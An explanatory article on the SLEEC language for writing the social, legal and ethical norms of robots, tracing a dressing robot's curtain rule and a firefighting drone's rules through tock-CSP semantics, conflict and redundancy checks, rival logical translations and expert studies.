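# The SLEEC rule language of Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues for the norms of autonomous agents

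## How principles of care became a written rule about opening curtains

SLEEC is a small formal language for writing down the norms that a robot or other autonomous agent must respect. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the five kinds of norm its designers wanted to capture. A rule reads almost like an English sentence containing "when", "then" and "unless". Each of these words has an exact meaning, so a computer can check whether two rules conflict, whether one of them is redundant, and whether a model of the agent complies with them. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) presented the language and a first tool for writing and checking rules. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues,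 2025) later gave the full grammar and its mathematical meaning.

Sinem Getir Yaman is a computer scientist at the University of York, which gives her title as research associate. The bibliography dblp lists her 2021 doctoral thesis at Humboldt University in Berlin, on modelling and verifying software that changes over time. According to York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), she works in its Centre for Assuring Autonomy on a project about the safety and security of advanced AI systems.

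The York group started from a practical complaint about published principles for AI and robots. UNESCO, the British Standards Institute and many others had called for respecting dignity, protecting privacy and doing no harm, but an engineer cannot test a robot's control software against the word "dignity". Getir Yaman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that engineers who want to follow such guidelines need methods and tools for turning them into requirements precise enough to check. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) still call the gap between principles and such requirements significant, and observe that principles this general tell a developer little about how to apply them to a particular machine.

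The rules came before the language. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) worked out how a group could get from abstract principles to rules in plain English. The paper's eight authors did not include Getir Yaman. They mentioned in closing that they were developing a formal language for such rules as a separate project. The York group then worked out the language's syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. The authorship statement in the 2025 paper credits all six authors with the conception. It credits the software to Getir Yaman, Pedro Ribeiro and Ana Cavalcanti, supervision to Cavalcanti and Radu Calinescu, and project administration to Getir Yaman and Calinescu. Beverley Townsend, of York Law School, and Colin Paterson contributed to the method and the first draft.

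### From principles to an English sentence

Townsend and colleagues developed their process on a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. The robot has moving arms, cameras, voice recognition, a touch screen, and links to a support team and to the home automation system, through which it can open and close the curtains. Before dressing someone, a human carer closes the curtains and asks permission without having to think about it, but a robot does these things only if somebody has built them in.

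The process has five stages, which users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers all carry out through discussion. They begin by listing principles. Townsend and colleagues draw on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that there are several basic duties with no fixed ranking, among them keeping faith, making amends, doing good, not harming, and justice. They add principles from medical ethics, law and AI guidelines. For the dressing robot, they select beneficence, the avoidance of harm, autonomy and privacy.

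Principles are too abstract to build into a robot directly, so in the second stage the participants choose more concrete stand-ins, which Townsend and colleagues call proxies. Consent and instructions are proxies for the user's autonomy. Privacy has two proxies, one for not being seen while partly dressed and one for the careful handling of personal data. The participants then match each proxy with something the robot can do. Voice recognition lets it take instructions, which supports autonomy, and control of the curtains affects visual privacy. A rule about distress is useless for a robot that cannot detect distress, so if the participants find they need such a rule, the developers may have to add that ability. Linking instructions to the curtains produces a preliminary rule that the robot should open the curtains if the user tells it to.

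In the third stage, the participants look for what could go wrong with that rule. A half-dressed user who asks for the curtains to be opened would be visible from the street, so the rule serves autonomy but puts privacy at risk. The participants also identify legal duties at this stage. Townsend and colleagues noted that under the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, detecting a user's distress might create a duty to tell the user about the detection, and they wrote a separate rule for that.

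The fourth stage deals with conflict, which Townsend and colleagues, following the philosopher John Horty, take to arise when an agent ought to do two things but cannot do both. Here the robot ought to obey the request and ought to keep the curtains closed. The participants only have to judge whether autonomy or privacy matters more in this setting, and they favour privacy for a person who is getting dressed. They keep the first rule but add the exception that, if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.

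Philosophers call such an exception a defeater. The term belongs to the study of defeasible reasoning, in which, unlike in deductive logic, new information can overturn a conclusion that was justified before. A defeater can supply a contrary reason that outweighs the first one, as when the user asks for the curtains to be opened but is undressed. The request still has some weight, but not enough to justify opening them. A defeater can also cut the link between the reason and the conclusion. If the voice asking for open curtains came from the television, there was never a request to weigh. Townsend and colleagues take the first idea from Jonathan Dancy and the second from John Pollock. They also follow Väyrynen and Knoks, who hold that moral principles have "unless" clauses built into them, so an exception is part of the principle rather than a breach of it.

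In the fifth stage, the participants record how the longer rule affects each principle, then repeat the process. The exception helps privacy and, because the robot gives its reason, explainability. It also reduces the user's autonomy, and the user may become very upset when a machine refuses a simple request. Townsend and colleagues class this distress as a high-severity harm and write a second exception. The robot now opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. In that case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

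They mention a further case, a dark room at night, where open curtains reveal nothing, but leave it out of the finished rule. They advise stopping when another round would add no more confidence, and accept that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater. They warn that applying principles is "never mechanical, always involves judgement", and may lead to revising the principles themselves. More discussion can reveal deeper disagreement instead of settling it, and there are "some deep moral conflicts that we may simply have to live with".

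In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), including Getir Yaman, add that people make the moral choice and the agent only executes the rules they have written. The paper does not claim that any such choice is correct. The curtain rule is likewise best read as one group's decision, for one robot, to put a distressed person's wish above that person's privacy. Another group might have had the robot offer a dressing gown first, or call a human carer, and nothing in the five stages would have proved either group wrong.

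### The same rule in the SLEEC language

The 2025 paper returns to a dressing robot, and the curtain rule appears there as Rule2. The remarks after the slashes are explanatory additions.

```
Rule2 when CurtainOpenRqt
      then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds    // the ordinary case
      unless userUnderDressed
      then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds     // privacy
      unless userDistressed > medium
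      then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds    // avoiding harm
```

A SLEEC specification has two blocks. The first, the definition block, declares everything that the rules may mention. For Rule2 it would look roughly like this:

```
def_start
  event CurtainOpenRqt
  event CurtainsOpened
  event RefuseRequest
  measure userUnderDressed: boolean
  measure userDistressed: scale(low, medium, high)
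def_end
```

An event is something that happens at an instant, such as the user's request or the robot's refusal. It may come from the agent, a person or another component, and by convention its name starts with a capital letter. A measure, whose name starts with a lowercase letter, is a value that the agent can look up immediately at any time. The measure userUnderDressed is true or false. Distress is measured on an ordered scale, so the rule can refer to any level above medium. A third type of measure is a number, such as room temperature. The block may also declare constants, written in capitals, for values that differ between installations or users. A constant called CURTAIN_DEADLINE could replace the 60 seconds, and the installer could set it higher in a house with slow blinds.

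A measure can involve a lot of guesswork. A thermometer is fairly reliable, but Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest that an agent might infer distress from a heart-rate monitor, images of the face and tone of voice. The rule is applied to the resulting value even if it is wrong. If the software mistakes panic for calm, the robot refuses an underdressed user's request and still complies with Rule2. The group lists adding probabilities to the language as future work, so that rule writers can deal with this kind of uncertainty.

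The second block holds the rules, and a handful of words do all the work in it:

- "When" introduces the trigger, which is always an event. The writer can add a condition on measures: "when CurtainOpenRqt and userUnderDressed" would bring a rule into force only for requests from a user who is not fully dressed.
- "Then" introduces the response, an event that must occur or, with "not" in front of it, must not occur for a stated time.
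- "Within" sets the deadline for a response, or the length of a ban.
- "Otherwise" gives a fallback for a missed deadline. One of the 2023 rules for the dressing robot requires a health check within 30 seconds and otherwise a call to support.
- "Unless" introduces a defeater, a condition on measures that usually comes with a replacement response. Without a replacement, the defeater simply cancels the obligation. Townsend and colleagues have an English rule of that shape: close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above.

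Rule2 contains two conditions, so there are four situations to work through.

| User underdressed? | Distress above medium? | Defeaters that are true | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither | Open the curtains within 60 seconds |
| Yes | No | The first | Refuse within 30 seconds |
| No | Yes | The second | Open the curtains within 60 seconds |
| Yes | Yes | Both | Open the curtains within 60 seconds |

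In the bottom row, one defeater calls for a refusal and the other for open curtains. In SLEEC, the last true defeater applies. When the York tool translates a rule into tock-CSP, the mathematical notation behind the checks, the translation tests the final "unless" first and the earlier one only if the final one is false. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, a group outside York, follow the same convention in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which applies SLEEC rules to a rehabilitation robot.

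So the order of the clauses sets the moral priority. Swapping the two would make the robot refuse every underdressed user, however distressed. The distress clause would then have no effect, because it would apply only to fully dressed users, and the robot would open the curtains for them anyway.

A programmer would probably have written this rule with "if" and "else", to the same effect: if distress is above medium, open; else if the user is underdressed, refuse; else open. Getir Yaman and colleagues considered such alternatives and report that their stakeholders strongly preferred "unless", particularly because it made rules with several defeaters easier to read. They give no measurements, but the preference makes sense. "Unless" keeps the order in which the participants reasoned, from normal practice to the exception to the exception's own exception, and a new exception can be added at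 the end without changing the rest. The "if" version reverses that order. De Sanctis and colleagues replaced "when" with "if" in their variant of the syntax but kept "unless".

Rule2 adds deadlines and a threshold for distress to the English sentence. Its label is also different. Townsend and colleagues classed both exceptions as ethical and social, while the 2025 paper classes the rule as cultural and empathetic, but the labels do not affect the checking. When the user is undressed, the English rule requires the robot to keep the curtains closed and explain why. A SLEEC response cannot combine two events, a limit that experts ran into when they tried the language, so Rule2 replaces both actions with the single event RefuseRequest. The robot therefore satisfies Rule2 once it has refused, even if it opens the curtains a moment later.

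The distress clause also has a gap. Under the formal definition, the robot reads both measures immediately after the request. Townsend and colleagues added the clause because a refusal might upset the user, but it doesn't help a user who is calm when asking and becomes distraught after the refusal, unless the user asks again. A further rule could stop the robot from refusing and then opening the curtains anyway by forbidding it to open them for, say, five minutes after a refusal. But if the distraught user asked again within those five minutes, Rule2 would require the robot to open the curtains and the new rule would forbid it.

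## What a rule means over time, worked through on a firefighting drone

The curtain rule and the five-minute ban clash because of their timing. Finding such clashes by computer requires a definition of which sequences of events each rule allows and how much time may pass between them. In their 2025 paper, Getir Yaman and colleagues explain this using a drone that looks for a fire at a warehouse, reports its position to a remote operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. The drone might film people near the building, and its alarm is too loud to use close to anyone.

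The paper gives four sample rules. Their numbering is separate from the dressing robot's, so Rule2 here has nothing to do with curtains.

| Rule | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rule1 | CameraStart, if personNearby is true | SoundAlarm, with no deadline |
| Rule2 | CameraStart, if personNearby is true | SoundAlarm in at most 2 seconds |
| Rule3 | SoundAlarm | No GoHome for 5 minutes |
| Rule4 | CameraStart | SoundAlarm, subject to two defeaters |

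In Rule1 and Rule2, the alarm warns a bystander that the drone is recording. Rule2 adds a deadline because a later warning might come after the recording has invaded the person's privacy. Rule3 keeps the drone away from its base after an alarm, since the operators may be there.

### From rule to process

CSP, short for communicating sequential processes, is a notation Tony Hoare introduced in 1978 for describing a system as a set of processes. At any given moment, each process accepts certain events and refuses all others. Events take no time. The timed version, tock-CSP, adds the event tock, which stands for one second in the York tool. In the trace "CameraStart, tock, tock, SoundAlarm", the alarm sounds two seconds after the camera starts.

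Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger, enforces its response and starts again:

```
Rule2 = TriggerRule2 ; MonitoringRule2 ; Rule2
```

The semicolons mean "and then". TriggerRule2 waits for CameraStart and then reads personNearby before another tock can occur. If somebody is there, MonitoringRule2 takes over; otherwise, the process goes back to waiting. It also accepts SoundAlarm while it waits, but this does not affect what follows, so an alarm just before the camera starts does not count as the warning.

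The second part enforces the deadline:

```
MonitoringRule2 = 2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)
```

The arrow means that SoundAlarm must happen before the process moves on, and Skip means that the process is finished. The "2 ◀" in front allows at most two tocks before the alarm. After the second tock, the process refuses a third, so the rule has no trace in which a third second passes without an alarm. A real drone cannot stop the clock, so a late alarm produces a trace that the rule does not allow, rather than a special "too late" event.

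Rule1 has the same process without the "2 ◀", so any number of tocks may pass. A drone that films a bystander and has not sounded its alarm after an hour still complies with Rule1, because the alarm could still come later. A required response without a deadline is therefore a very weak obligation.

The drone may also be unable to sound the alarm in time, perhaps because the loudspeaker is broken or another rule forbids the noise so close to a person. Rule2_a extends Rule2 with "otherwise GoHome", and its monitoring part becomes:

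```
(SoundAlarm → Skip) △₂ (GoHome → Skip)
```

The triangle is a timed interrupt. The left side applies for two tocks, and then the right side replaces it. From then on, only GoHome satisfies the rule, even if the alarm sounds late. GoHome has no deadline here, so this obligation is as weak as Rule1 unless the writer adds one. The process also doesn't distinguish between reasons for the alarm's silence, so a drone with a working loudspeaker can comply by waiting two seconds and flying home. Formally, "otherwise" introduces a second option that opens after a delay, although the English word suggests a remedy for failure.

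A ban is translated into a pause, so the monitoring part of Rule3, which bans GoHome for five minutes, is Wait(300), in seconds. During that time the process accepts only tock. Then the rule starts again and GoHome is allowed. A sample rule in Getir Yaman and colleagues' 2023 paper forbade opening the curtains for an undressed user and gave no time limit. Taken literally, it would have stopped the robot from ever opening the curtains again, even once the user had dressed. The grammar in their later preprint accepts a ban only with a "within" clause, to avoid disabling an event for good. The ban still depends on the clock and not on whether the reason for it persists, so Rule3 forbids GoHome for the full five minutes even if the alarm stops after ten seconds.

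Rule4 is the one with defeaters:

```
Rule4 when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
      unless personNearby then GoHome
      unless temperature > 35
```

Its monitoring part reads both measures immediately and then chooses a branch:

```
if temperature > 35 then Skip
else if personNearby then (GoHome → Skip)
else (SoundAlarm → Skip)
```

Normally the drone sounds its alarm. If a person is nearby, probably a firefighter, it goes home instead. If the temperature is above 35 °C, a fire is probably close by. The paper treats this as more important than a bystander's privacy, so the rule imposes no obligation and the drone may film freely. The last defeater comes first in the translation, as it does for the curtain rule.

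### When two rules conflict

The York method compares two rules by running their processes in parallel. An event can happen only when the process for each rule that mentions it accepts it. A further process gives both rules the same value for each measure, such as whether a person is nearby. As printed, this process repeats its first reading for ever, which would hide a clash that arises only when a measure changes. But elsewhere in the paper, Getir Yaman and colleagues say their software lets the values change with every time unit, so it seems to check more cases than the printed definition allows.

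Two rules are free of conflict if, after every trace that the pair allows, some continuation contains at least one event other than tock. This condition fails if the pair can reach a deadlock, where no event can happen, not even tock, or a timed deadlock, where the clock keeps running but no other event is possible. The model checker FDR, which explores all behaviours of a finite model, tests for each separately. The method skips pairs of rules with no events in common, because they cannot interfere.

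The paper's example of a deadlock adds a rule about the battery:

```
RuleA when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25
      then GoHome within 1 minutes
```

If there is no sign of fire, the drone should return to base while it still can and resume work later. FDR finds a trace in which RuleA and Rule3 cannot both hold, even though this requirement sounds compatible with keeping away from base after an alarm.

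| Second | Event | RuleA | Rule3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BatteryCritical, with a temperature of 20 | Requires GoHome by second 60 | Waits for an alarm |
| 13 | SoundAlarm | Has 47 seconds left | Forbids GoHome until second 313 |
| 60 | None possible | Refuses another tock | Refuses GoHome |

The 13 seconds are arbitrary. An alarm at any time during RuleA's one-minute limit, if the drone has not yet gone home, leaves it unable to obey both rules. So does an alarm less than four minutes before the battery warning, because the five-minute ban on going home then outlasts RuleA's deadline. A drone could avoid this by going home at once or keeping its alarm off, but under the York definition one bad trace is enough for a conflict. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) also describes a narrower kind, the "vacuous" conflict,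 in which triggering a rule always leads to a violation. The York test is more useful for a pair like this one, which causes trouble only when an alarm and a low battery come close together.

FDR outputs the problem as a bare list of events and tocks. According to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), people without a technical background find such counterexamples hard to interpret. Someone has to turn the list into a story like the one in the table before a lawyer or fire officer can decide which rule should take precedence.

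The paper's second pair of conflicting rules has no deadlines. BatteryCritical triggers both RuleC and RuleD, and each has one defeater for a person nearby and another for heat:

| Situation | RuleC requires | RuleD requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby, 35 °C or below | CameraStart | CameraStart |
| Person nearby, 35 °C or below | GoHome | SoundAlarm |
| Above 35 °C, with or without a person nearby | SoundAlarm | GoHome |

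Suppose the battery becomes critical with a person nearby and a temperature of 33. RuleC requires GoHome and RuleD requires SoundAlarm. The formal meaning makes it impossible for the drone to do both, although most readers would tell it to. Once a rule is in one branch, its process accepts only the event in that branch and refuses every other event in the rule. RuleC includes SoundAlarm as its response to heat, so it blocks the alarm until GoHome occurs. RuleD blocks GoHome in the same way. The result is a timed deadlock, in which time passes but neither event can ever happen.

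So the conflict comes partly from a convention that the English words do not reveal. It may still be a useful warning, since two people have apparently given different instructions for the same emergency. But because SoundAlarm is Rule3's trigger, the convention also makes Rule3 forbid a second alarm, as well as GoHome, during its 300-second wait. If the operator restarts the camera a minute after the first alarm and a person is still nearby, Rule2 requires another alarm within two seconds and Rule3 forbids it. These two sample rules therefore conflict under the published definitions, although nothing in the wording of Rule3 suggests a ban on alarms.

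### When a rule is redundant

Rule1 and Rule2 have the same trigger and response, but only Rule2 has a deadline. Rule1 therefore allows every trace that Rule2 allows, so Rule1 is redundant. In general, a rule is redundant with respect to another if it permits every behaviour that the other permits, with the same values for the measures. The comparison ignores events that the stricter rule does not mention. It must include the tocks, although the printed definition does not list tock among a rule's events. Without them, Rule1 and Rule2 would have the same traces, and each would make the other redundant.

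FDR checks this as a refinement, testing whether every trace of one process is also a trace of another. The 2023 tool marks conflicts as errors and redundant rules as warnings. A redundant rule does not harm the agent, and Getir Yaman and colleagues note that it may help people see what their other rules imply.

### Whether ordinary logic would do

The York group chose tock-CSP because it can compare rules with one another and also compare a rule with a model of the agent. The 2025 paper argues that first-order logic could have handled only the comparison of rules, and that temporal logic, which adds notions such as "always" and "eventually", could have handled only the model checking of an agent. The group's *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) still covers the checking of both rules and software designs.

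Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), a group at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, think a much simpler logic is enough. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, they translate rules into propositional logic, in which every statement is either true or false. The robot adds what it senses to the rules, and a standard solver works out which obligations follow. The robot can then use the rules to make decisions, and engineers can check the rules beforehand. Working out the obligations is coNP-complete, so the worst cases are hard, but developers can use existing solvers and logic programming languages such as Prolog instead of a specialised tool.

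Troquard and colleagues begin with the ordinary meaning of "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely from there. The sentence only settles what happens if she is not in Rome. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, they therefore read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which is equivalent to the inclusive "A or B". A SLEEC rule usually adds what to do when the exception holds, so they give the longer form two halves:

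```
A unless B, in which case C  =  (if not B then A) and (if B then C)
```

Their argument is persuasive for the rules they set out to translate, the English rules of Townsend and colleagues, which have no deadlines. It does not extend to the drone's rules. Without time, Rule1 and Rule2 are the same rule, and the clash between RuleA and Rule3, which leaves no way to continue at second 60, disappears.

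Checking for consistency in propositional logic also finds fewer conflicts than the York test does. Troquard and colleagues use one variable for an obligation to open the curtains and another for an obligation not to. A solver can make both true unless an engineer adds a constraint that they exclude each other. Even then, two contradictory rules count as consistent, because both are satisfied if nobody makes the request. The engineer therefore also has to add the assumption that someone has made it.

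### Two meanings for the same defeaters

The two groups also disagree about what a chain of defeaters means. In their main translation, Troquard and colleagues consider a later defeater only if all the earlier ones are true. The York translation tests the last defeater first, whether or not the others are true. The two translations give different instructions for Rule4 when it is hot and nobody is nearby.

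| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | York meaning | Main translation by Troquard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The curtain rule does not show this difference because its second defeater restores the original response. If the user is dressed and distressed, the curtains open either way.

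Neither reading is a mistake. They correspond to different places for the brackets, and Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the other bracketing is possible. The York grammar can express both, because curly brackets can attach a defeater to a particular response. This version gives the drone the instructions in the last column:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then {GoHome unless temperature > 35}
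```

A writer who leaves out the brackets gets the York default, and may not realise that there was a choice to make.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object to "unless" itself. They argue that reading it as an inclusive "or" fails when a rule has several defeaters, because "p or q or r" is not equivalent to "(p or q) and (p or r)". Let p be "the alarm sounds", q "a person is nearby" and r "it is hot". If a person is nearby on a cool day and the alarm stays silent, the first formula is true and the second is false, because the first excuses the drone from sounding the alarm when either defeater holds, while the second requires both.

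They direct this objection at Townsend and colleagues and at Troquard and colleagues, and recommend writing "if", "then" and "else" instead. It does not affect the tock-CSP semantics, where "unless" never means "or". The York translation already turns a chain of defeaters into nested "if" and "else" branches in a fixed order. The objection is limited even against the work it targets, because the two-part formula for "unless ... in which case" is an if-then-else.

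Assadi and Inverardi give a general template for the replacement that begins "if c0 then a0, else if c1 then a1", where c0 is the original "when" condition. Applied literally to Rule4, this template would make the drone sound the alarm every time the camera started and consider the defeaters only when the camera had not started. Their curtain example avoids this problem because it begins with a different condition, that the user is dressed.

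### More kinds of timing in FRET

The simplest way to answer the complaint that propositional logic cannot express time is to use a temporal logic. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) does this by extending FRET, NASA's tool for managing the requirements of safety-critical systems, which translates structured English into temporal logic. In the extension, a SLEEC rule can have a scope, such as "in", "before" or "after" some condition, and one of ten timings, including "immediately", "until" and "eventually". A rule could then forbid the drone to go home while the alarm is sounding, which Rule3 can only approximate with a fixed period of five minutes.

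Beyond consistency, FRET checks whether requirements are realizable, meaning that some system could meet them whatever its surroundings do. Mirani and colleagues give the example of a nursing-home robot that must not open a window in freezing weather but must open it when a dressed user asks. The two requirements are consistent, since the user might ask only on warm days, but they are not realizable, because the robot controls neither the weather nor the user. The tool reports a cold-day request as the counterexample. The paper removes the conflict by restricting the second requirement to requests made when it is not freezing, though the revised rule no longer specifies how the robot should respond to someone who asks on a freezing day.

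This result weakens the York group's claim that temporal logic would not have supported checking rules against one another. The York tools still do things that SLEECinFRET does not, including detecting redundant rules and handling "otherwise". York's researchers no longer rely on tock-CSP alone. Calinescu and colleagues describe its checks on pairs of rules as complementary to a logic-based method that examines a whole set.

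SLEECinFRET translates defeaters as Troquard and colleagues do, so if an engineer copied Rule4 into it and changed only the keywords, the drone would have to sound its alarm when the temperature is high and nobody is nearby. The York tool requires nothing in that case.

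## What experts wrote for a dressing robot and what the checks found

The York group wrote the drone's rules as samples to explain its definitions. The group has also run its checks on larger sets of rules for the drone and the dressing robot, in a small trial in 2023 and a fuller study in 2025.

| Agent and year | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Rules left after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
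| Dressing robot, 2023 | 9 | 4 | 2 | Not reported |
| Drone, 2023 | 7 | 1 | 7 | Not reported |
| Dressing robot, 2025 | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Drone, 2025 | 17 | 8 | 22 | 9 |

### The 2023 trial

Getir Yaman and colleagues ran the first trial with SLEECVAL, an extension to the Eclipse programming environment. It highlights keywords, points out badly formed rules and translates the rules into tock-CSP for FDR to check. One of the four conflicts it found in the robot's rules was an early form of the curtain problem. RuleA requires the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, but RuleB forbids it to open them if the user is undressed.

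FDR's counterexample is "OpenCurtainsRequested, userUndressed.true, tock, tock, tock". An undressed user asks for open curtains, three seconds pass, and then nothing more can happen, because RuleA requires the curtains to be open before a fourth tock and RuleB forbids opening them. Townsend and colleagues had already found this clash between autonomy and privacy by discussion. The tool found it from the wording of the rules, but people still had to decide which value should take priority.

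The drone's one conflict is less clear. Both rules apply when the battery becomes critical. The first requires the alarm if the temperature is above 35 °C or the drone detects a person. The second also requires the alarm, but if the drone detects a person it must go home instead, and above 35 °C the rule requires nothing. With a person nearby on a cool day, the tool reported that the first rule required the alarm and the second prohibited it. The two rules seem compatible under the definitions the group published in 2025. Neither has a deadline, so the drone can go home, which completes the second rule, and then sound the alarm. The group revised the semantics between the two papers, so the number of conflicts depends partly on the version of the tool.

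Eight lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists, roboticists and human factors experts also tried SLEECVAL on their own projects, which included autonomous cars and healthcare systems. They found the language intuitive and liked the highlighting and error messages, but wanted something easier to understand than FDR's raw output. Getir Yaman and colleagues call this a preliminary study and give no scores or error counts. The study is evidence that people from several professions can write SLEEC rules, but it does not show how often those rules mean what their writers intended.

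### Five experts and their rules

For the 2025 study, Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts. Their fields were psychology and ethics; law and ethics; ethics; moral psychology and law; and engineering and goal modelling. Each expert first wrote rules alone, and later sessions let them negotiate and work together. The researchers encouraged them to imagine abilities that the two machines lacked, to test the language on a wider range of rules.

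The experts wrote 14 rules for the dressing robot. Six used only abilities already in the robot's design, and eight needed new ones. One rule gives the robot two minutes to finish dressing an underdressed user, 90 seconds if the room is below 19 degrees and 60 seconds if it is below 17. Another has the robot choose clothes according to the user's gender and preferences, with exceptions for the user's advice, a medical emergency and a missing garment. The researchers evaluating the language added seven synthetic rules to test other parts of it, for a total of 21. For the drone, they combined 13 expert rules with four samples of their own.

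The experts had to change some rules because the language requires a time limit on every ban and allows only one event in each response. They also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with numbers. Some of the published rules get around the single-event limit with names such as InformBystanderAndSprayWater, which FDR treats as a single event unrelated to SprayWater. FDR would therefore find no conflict between a rule that forbids SprayWater and one that requires InformBystanderAndSprayWater, although no drone could obey both.

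Naming also caused all three conflicts among the robot's rules, because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities. Suppose two experts write that the robot must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must refuse. One calls the measure userUnderDressed and the other userUndressed. FDR then checks a case where the first is true and the second is false, so one rule requires the robot to refuse and the other requires it to open the curtains. The experts resolved each conflict by deleting one of the two rules.

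This result was useful because mismatched names could cause trouble later in the robot's software. But the checks found no clash of values in the robot's 21 rules, so the robot study gives little evidence about whether the tool can uncover moral disagreements between experts. The curtain pair from 2023 gives better evidence.

FDR reported eight conflicts and 22 redundancies among the drone's 17 rules. The experts removed two rules because of conflicts, split another and made the names consistent. Getir Yaman and colleagues do not say how many of the eight conflicts came only from inconsistent names. They attribute the many redundancies to the drone's limited abilities, which led most of the experts to write similar rules. Removing five rules and combining or reorganising others resolved the redundancies and left nine rules. For the robot, the paper lists three deletions for conflicts and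 three for redundancies. That would leave 15 rules instead of the reported 16, so one deletion is probably listed under both.

In a session of about two hours, the researchers showed the experts every pair the tool had flagged, and the experts agreed that all the problems were real. The researchers and experts also looked by hand for conflicts and redundancies the tool had missed, and the paper reports none. This is fairly good evidence that the tool raises few false alarms. The evidence that it misses little is weaker, since nobody planted known errors in the rules or asked a separate group to review them without seeing the tool's results.

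The experts liked checking rules in pairs, because handling a large set at once can be overwhelming. They also wanted the tool to explain what caused a conflict. The York group has also applied the language more widely. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, count 199 rules in seven specification files and mention six experts who used the software in nine case studies, in fields such as education, manufacturing and transport. They report positive feedback but give no measurements.

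### Checking the robot's design

A robot can still break a consistent set of rules. SLEEC-TK, the toolkit that the 2024 paper introduced, therefore does what SLEECVAL could do and also checks the robot's design. An engineer draws the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language with states, transitions between them and time limits. RoboTool, the software for RoboChart, translates the diagram into tock-CSP so that FDR can check it against each rule and report which rules the design satisfies.

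The design conforms to a rule if everything the design can do is something the rule allows. In terms of traces:

```
For every trace t1 of the design,
there is a trace t2 of the rule such that
  t1 and t2 contain the same rule events in the same order and at the same times,
  and the rule's measures have the same values in both.
```

The design may do other things between these events and read other measures. Calinescu and colleagues add that a rule about temperature does not require the robot to have a thermometer if it can get the information another way. The check covers only the diagram, so a real robot that fails to notice a fall can still break a rule that its design satisfies.

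A rule can be checked only if the design also contains every event the rule mentions, which left five of the robot's 16 rules and two of the drone's nine. One of the drone's two rules barred it from going home within five minutes of an alarm. The design broke this rule because the drone could sound its alarm and fly home a second later with a low battery, but it satisfied a revised version that applied only if the battery was charged. The design also broke the other rule, which required an alarm instead of a return home when the battery was critical, a person was nearby and the temperature was high. The design needed changing because it sent the drone home without checking again for people.

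The robot's design satisfied four of its five rules, including the curtain rule, which requires open curtains for a highly distressed user. But Getir Yaman and colleagues write that the design opens the curtains only if the user is "neither underdressed nor highly distressed". Either their description of the diagram is wrong or the check should have failed.

The design failed Rule4, which covers an abandoned attempt at dressing:

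```
Rule4 when DressingAbandoned
      then {RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
            otherwise {SupportCalled
                       unless not assentToSupportCalls}}
```

The user has two minutes to agree to another attempt. After that, the robot must call support, unless the user does not assent to the call. The robot also calls support after a fall, and a separate part of the design handles that. The engineer had given this call a limit of one minute. FDR's counterexample combines the two situations:

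| Event | What it means |
|---|---|
| UserFallen | The monitoring part of the design detects a fall |
| DressingStarted | The dressing part starts work |
| assentToSupportCalls.true | The user assents to a call |
| CallSupport | The call begins, and SupportCalled must follow within 60 seconds |
| roomTemperature.−2 | The dressing part reads the temperature |
| DressingAbandoned | Rule4 now accepts only RetryAgreed for two minutes |

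The two parts of the design run independently, so the model allows the robot to start dressing someone who has just fallen, though that would be strange. The design then has to complete the call within a minute, but Rule4 does not allow SupportCalled for two minutes.

The ban on calling support during those two minutes comes not from the wording of Rule4 but from the convention that produced the clash between the drone's RuleC and RuleD. Under that convention, a rule waiting for one response blocks the other events it mentions. So the design fails because the robot might call support for a fallen person before the two minutes are up.

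The researchers consulted a domain expert, who agreed that the one-minute limit was too strict, and they concluded that the design should relax it. They describe the limit as an extra requirement that the engineer had followed. Relaxing it is a doubtful solution, though, because Rule3, as printed in the same paper, also requires a call within one minute of a fall, and a slower design could break that rule.

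Relaxing the limit would not satisfy Rule4 either. A later deadline still allows an early call, so the design would keep the traces that Rule4 forbids. To satisfy Rule4 as written, the design would have to delay the call until the two minutes were over or the user had agreed to another attempt. The paper does not report a second check. Giving the call in Rule4 its own name, such as DressingHelpCalled, would be safer because the rule would no longer restrict calls about falls.

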